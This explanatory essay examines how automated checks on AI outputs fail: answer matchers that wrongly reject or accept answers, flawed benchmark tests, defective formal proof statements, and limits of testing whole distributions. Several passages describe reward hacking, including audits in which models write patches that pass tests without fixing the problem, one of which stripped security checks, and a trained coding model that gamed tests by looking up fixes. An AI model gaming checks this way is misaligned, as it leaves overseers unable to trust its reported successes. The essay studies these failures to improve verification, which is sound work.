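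The researchers used five language models to write the checks, with GPT-4.1's outputs on four benchmarks as training data. They then applied the same checks, unchanged, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs on the same problems. This tests the checks on new solutions to old problems, the kind of shift a reliable verifier should withstand. They scored the checks with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when checks accept bad outputs or reject good ones.

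The 20 rounds of revision usually improved the checks on the new model's outputs too. The largest gain was on IFBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, where the checks Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote improved by 54.4 points, from 25.1 to 79.5. But revision brought no gain or made the checks worse in 4 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and writer.

The failures were concentrated on ComplexFuncBench, where a model has to call several functions in the right order. All five sets of checks scored 4 to 35 points lower on the new model's outputs than on the old one's. The set written by GPT-5.4 fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Four of the five sets had also scored 49.7 before revision, which suggests that they gave nearly every output the same verdict.

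Scores would probably have dropped somewhat even without a change of model, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best of several runs on the same data that guided the revisions. F1 also depends on the share of good outputs, which differs between the two models. Across all benchmarks, scores were lower on the new model's outputs in 14 of 20 cases and higher in the other six.

We would expect these mixed results from the theory. The method chooses checks for their accuracy on a sample of one model's outputs, so in Balcan and colleagues' terms they are simple verifiers, with no guarantee for another model's outputs. Writing the checks as programs does not change this. A function that tests whether an answer has the right format always returns the same result for the same input, but the link between the right format and a correct answer was learned from GPT-4.1. The functions also rely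 on a language model to extract the information they test, such as the final answer, and it can make mistakes.

The checks were still useful as feedback. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft before answering, its accuracy rose by 17.0 points on IFBench, 6.6 on competition mathematics, 3.9 on programming and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench. The labels used to develop the checks came from the same benchmarks, so gains on new problems could be smaller.

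A general language model can also serve as the verifier without being trained for the task, which avoids fitting it to one generator's outputs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves such a verifier by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of using only the most likely score. On Terminal-Bench, where AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands, a finer scoring scale raised the share of pairs in which the verifier preferred the successful attempt from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using the full method to choose among several attempts solved 86.5% of the tasks. A perfect verifier choosing among all the attempts on the benchmark's public leaderboard would have reached 98.9%.

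## What a passed check does not establish

Even an exact check shows only that an output satisfies the specification, and users usually want more. The specification may leave out part of what they had in mind, a defect may appear only months later, and outputs that are each correct may still form a bad collection.

### Right answers in the wrong form

A checker for mathematics problems should accept an answer if it equals the reference answer. In practice, the checker is a program that finds the answer in a text, tidies its format and compares it with the reference. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers on 4,990 reference answers. Xin rewrote the answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection of a rewritten answer was a mistake.

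The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Each rate covers only the kinds of rewriting that the checker is meant to handle, so the sets of answers differ somewhat. Two of the checkers were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Under the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another checker gave no verdict on 12.7% of the answers, usually because it could not read them, but accepted all the rest.

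These are not error rates for ordinary use, because language models don't vary the format of their answers the way the audit did. But the problem also occurs with real outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 model answers, 38.5% of which were correct.

The checker that sometimes gave no verdict also accepted wrong answers. It allows an error of one part in 10,000, which may suit a measurement but not a count. In Xin's tests, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. If the right answer is a million, it accepts any answer within 100 of it.

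Checkers for scientific software can accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. An audit of 200 cases in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found two circuit outputs that were wrong by one unit but within the checker's tolerance. The checker also wrongly rejected six surfaces that had the right shape but used a different mesh.

### Why tests accept and answer matchers reject

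An answer matcher compares an output with an answer known to be right. A match is good evidence that the output is right, but the matcher may not recognise every form a right answer can take, so most of its errors are false rejections.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs. If the tests are fair, every correct program passes, but so does any program that fails only on other inputs. The suite's errors are therefore mostly false acceptances. For example, a function that takes ten yes-or-no values and returns yes or no has 1,024 possible inputs. If twenty tests check 20 of them, 2^1,004 different functions pass, and only one of them is correct.

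A few tests can work well on ordinary programs because almost nobody would write most of the incorrect functions that pass them. The tests work less well when a person or a training process searches for a program that passes.

The numerical tolerance above also makes a matcher accept wrong answers, and tests also reject correct programs if they demand something the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 often failed to solve, taken from a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

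In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular details of the code. One test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. OpenAI reviewed only problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate of flawed problems is probably lower among the rest. Even so, the flawed problems it found make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

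### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for false acceptances in 49 problems from the same benchmark. Rajan gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 each problem, its tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. The model wrote up to three patches (changes to the code) meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. To confirm that a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix, Rajan ran both on the same inputs and compared the results.

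On 11 of the 49 problems (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. One patch applied the right database settings only for the exact file names in the tests. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi still cite 28.5%. The earlier version had not compared the patches with the reference fix, and on three problems the only passing patches were the reference fix itself.

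The result depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches on 57.8% of the problems on average, or 32.0% when it could not see the reference fix. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives that differ only in unimportant cases. If we count only differences on inputs the problem description mentions, the rates fall to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one with the reference fix. The 49 problems come from just two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

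Even when a problem's tests would pass a wrong patch, models will not necessarily submit one. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, attackers found wrong patches that passed on 9 of 112 problems (8.0%). Rajan reviewed 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the same benchmark and confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%). Those models were trying to solve the problems. The 8.0% figure matters more for training, because a policy rewarded for passing could learn to write wrong patches that pass.

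Estimates of the lower figure also vary widely. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, although it used different models, attempts and rules for confirming an error. Strict rules tend to give low estimates. *SWE-Proof* (2026), for example, audits patches that have passed hidden tests and rejects a patch only if it finds a real violation, so an inconclusive result still counts as a pass.

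Tests added to block wrong patches can also reject correct ones. When a language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the reference fix. Another model did not reliably judge whether the new tests worked. Of 61 verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, 30 were false when Rajan ran the tests.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof covers every case, but a proof checker confirms only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 defects.

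These totals are not error rates, because many of the versions contain the same problems and some warnings are false alarms. Half of the proven defects are also of one kind and come from one benchmark, ProverBench, where the files use axioms or placeholders that a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

Other defects come from Lean's conventions. For non-negative whole numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so the formula (n − 5) + 5 = n fails when n is 3, although it holds in ordinary arithmetic. Another problem, about the smallest period of a sequence, required that no smaller number be a period. Zero counts as a period of every sequence, so no sequence could meet the condition. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could solve the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

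Such defects can push a benchmark score up or down. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected ones. In another benchmark, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

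No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches the intended one, so someone has to compare them, as experts did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether every fixed check eventually fails

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, argues that every checker tests a substitute for what people want, because people often cannot state a requirement until they see an output that violates it. Training widens the gap between the substitute and the real aim, since a policy learns to exploit any difference between them. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their checkers. It also says that for coding agents, checking solutions has become harder than generating them.

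The team's main experiment supports part of this argument, since a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated more. The team trained a model on coding tasks with tests as the reward, both with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious actions such as looking up the original fix. Across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed an average of 68.8% of tasks, but 28.6 percentage points of that came from attempts the monitor would have flagged. The model trained with the monitor passed 61.1%, with only 0.6 points from flagged attempts.

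The team also used the monitor to identify cheating in the final evaluation, so any trick it missed counted as an honest success. They updated the monitor during training but report no comparison with a fixed one, so the experiment doesn't show that the updates were necessary. Some of the flagged patches may have been correct, since a model that copies the original fix submits working code. In those cases the tests correctly passed the code, but they could not show whether the model had solved the problem itself.

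Another of the team's experiments suggests that checking is not always the main obstacle. Training on 9,139 randomly chosen coding attempts raised a model's score from 11.4 to 21.6. Training on the same number approved by a model-based evaluator raised it to 23.5. Training somewhat longer on all 19,050 attempts, without an evaluator, raised it to 24.8.

In a footnote, *The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, by which no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This adds little to the argument. The theorem concerns properties with an exact definition, while the paper's main point is that people can't fully define what they want. It also holds regardless of the generator's strength, so it gives no reason to expect checking to become harder over time. And a buyer can insist on programs that are easy to check, as in the earlier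 example of programs that halt.

The team's conclusion is convincing for specifications that substitute for something else. But if a user wants only the product of two matrices, Freivalds' test checks whether the output is that product, and a stronger generator does not make the test less reliable.

Many checks lie between these extremes, and failed attacks are weak evidence that they are sound. Rajan had an AI agent attack the graders of 61 scientific tasks, with up to an hour for each, and none of the attacks passed. Corrupting the reference outputs in known ways showed that 5 of 40 such graders accepted wrong results. The agent had attacked four of those five without success.

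### Defects that inspection misses

People can know what they want and still be unable to tell whether they have it. Wentworth's essay on checking and generating gives everyday examples. A shopper can't tell by inspection which fridge will be best over many years. Someone who pays a contractor for part of an app may receive a lot of C code and have no easy way to tell whether it contains security holes. A formal proof could help, but stating the requirements precisely enough may take as much work as writing the code.

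One response to Wentworth is that nobody can describe a method, however slow, for picking the best fridge by a person's own long-term values, so a faster computer would not help. This means choosing a fridge is not a hard computing problem in the usual sense, unlike counting safe arrangements of guards, where it is easy to describe a method that works but takes far too long.

Security defects are hard to find because one rare input can be enough to exploit them. Suppose a program unlocks only for one secret 64-bit number. A million random tests have about a one in 18 trillion chance of hitting it, but an attacker who knows the number can send it every time.

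Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training examples for an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on inputs that the problem description covered, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong. One patch had removed security checks from code that issues login tokens, including the requirement for an encrypted connection. In a separate attack on a newer benchmark, a patch added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the option rejected only the two that the tests used.

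Other defects take time to appear. The Qwen Team points out that tests accept both a repair of the underlying fault and a workaround that only hides the symptoms. The workaround may cause trouble when someone next changes the code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) can reveal some of these defects because its coding agents must build on their own earlier code. Most steps also re-test earlier behaviour, so an agent usually cannot pass a new step if it has broken what it built before. But such a benchmark can only expose defects that matter before its last step.

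Even the outcome may not show which part was bad. Wentworth describes a product made by 100 workers that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. If each part has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the product works 37% of the time. When it fails, the chance that a particular part was faulty rises only from 1% to 1.6%, so the worker who made it learns very little.

### Whether checking has to be easy

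Wentworth's wider question is whether people can hand AI safety research over to AI systems and check the results. Wentworth says this would make sense if checking were generally easy, but takes everyday goods as evidence that it isn't.

A reply from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's side is that checking only has to be easier than making. Buyers may overlook flaws in a keyboard or a food container, but on this view that matters only if they could make a better one from scratch more easily than notice the flaws.

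The reply is right about the choice between buying and making, but people can also go without, and then the absolute quality of their checks matters. Suppose a tool would bring its user a net benefit of $100, but has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would cost $2,000. Buying it loses $100 on average. Making a safe version might cost $1,000, which is worse, so the user should do without the tool. A better check that cut the risk to 1% would make the tool worth buying, with an average gain of $80.

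The two sides therefore disagree partly about which options exist. The reply takes progress in AI as given, but accepts that the difficulty of checking matters for whether people should try to slow that progress. It argues that once AI systems are more capable than people, their research will improve the odds for later systems if they are trustworthy, and if they are not, more research by people alone is unlikely to change much. This is a reasonable argument for delegating research when the systems are coming anyway, but anyone who could still delay them would want to know whether they are trustworthy, which requires a check.

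### One correct answer, repeated

Some properties belong to a collection of outputs and not to any single one. For example, a website might require passwords with 12 characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. A generator that returns the same valid password every time always passes this check. It is useless, because anyone who receives a password from it knows everyone else's. If the check is the only reward in training, the generator gets no extra reward for producing different passwords.

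Calibration also involves many outputs. A forecast that gives an event a 90% chance isn't necessarily wrong if the event doesn't happen. With 400 such forecasts, we can measure how often the events happen to within about 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Bias involves many outputs too. A story about a male doctor is acceptable, but a generator that makes nearly all its doctors men may not be. Measuring the share of men to within 2 points takes about 2,500 stories.

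These tests require few resources because each measures a single number that the developer chose in advance. A list of such numbers, like a specification, can leave out something important. A shift in the prompts can also make the results wrong, even if the rule for classifying each output is exact.

The rarer a failure is, the more outputs a developer must test to rule it out. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a million is bad, a developer needs about 3 million outputs without a failure. But a sound checker that examines every output in use will stop every bad one, however rare bad outputs are. It can't catch repetition this way unless it also keeps a record of earlier outputs.

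### Testing a whole distribution

A developer can test whether the outputs follow a known distribution, rather than list properties to check. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) defines successful generation as producing new samples from a good approximation of the original distribution. No single sample can show whether a generator meets that standard.

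The simplest case is a generator that should produce k outputs equally often. Two independent outputs are then identical with probability 1/k. If the generator is at a total variation distance of ε or more from equal frequencies, this probability is at least

(1 + 4ε²)/k.

This is because the chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities, which exceeds 1/k by the sum of the squared deviations from 1/k. The sizes of the deviations add up to at least 2ε. For a given total, the sum of their squares is smallest when all k deviations have the same size, so the squares add up to at least k(2ε/k)² = 4ε²/k.

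With k at a million and ε at 0.1, matches are at least 4% more common than they should be. A sample of 100,000 outputs contains about 5 billion pairs. If the generator is right, about 5,000 of these match, with a standard deviation of about 71. If half the outputs are 20% too common and the other half 20% too rare, the distance is 0.1 and about 5,200 pairs match. A cut-off of 5,100 matches misclassifies the generator about 8% of the time in either case. If a generator always repeats the same output, all 5 billion pairs match, and its first two outputs would already be strong evidence against it.

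A sample size on the order of √k/ε² is also enough to test whether data come from any other known distribution over k outcomes, and in the worst case no test can work with a much smaller sample. The table ignores constant factors and uses natural logarithms.

| Task | Outputs needed | With k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Check one output against a rule | 1 | 1 |
| Distinguish an exact match from a distance of ε | √k/ε² | 100,000 |
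| Do the same while tolerating smaller differences | k/(ε² log k) | 7 million |
| Learn the distribution | k/ε² | 100 million |

With its constant factor of a quarter, the counting method described earlier learns the distribution from 25 million outputs.

The tolerant test is often the relevant one, because real generators almost never match a distribution exactly. Suppose a generator imitates a shop whose staff use a million wordings equally often, but it uses one of them an extra 1% of the time. Customers would hardly notice, and the distance is only 0.01. Yet 100,000 replies would contain about 1,000 copies of that wording, which form about 500,000 matching pairs, a hundred times the expected number. The exact test would reject this generator far more decisively than one at a distance of 0.1 with evenly spread errors. A developer who wants to accept the first generator and reject the second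 has to estimate the distance, which takes almost as much data as learning the distribution.

For many kinds of output, even the exact test is impractical. There are about 5 × 10^23 possible passwords of 12 printable characters, so the test would need a sample of about 70 trillion passwords. Developers can test simpler properties instead, such as whether all characters are equally common, but the passwords may still follow a pattern that those tests miss.

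The tests also assume that the outputs are independent random draws. A generator can instead compute its passwords from one fixed secret number, using an algorithm whose results look random to every feasible test. The passwords will pass, but anyone who learns the number can predict them all. To rule this out, the developer has to examine how the generator gets its random numbers.
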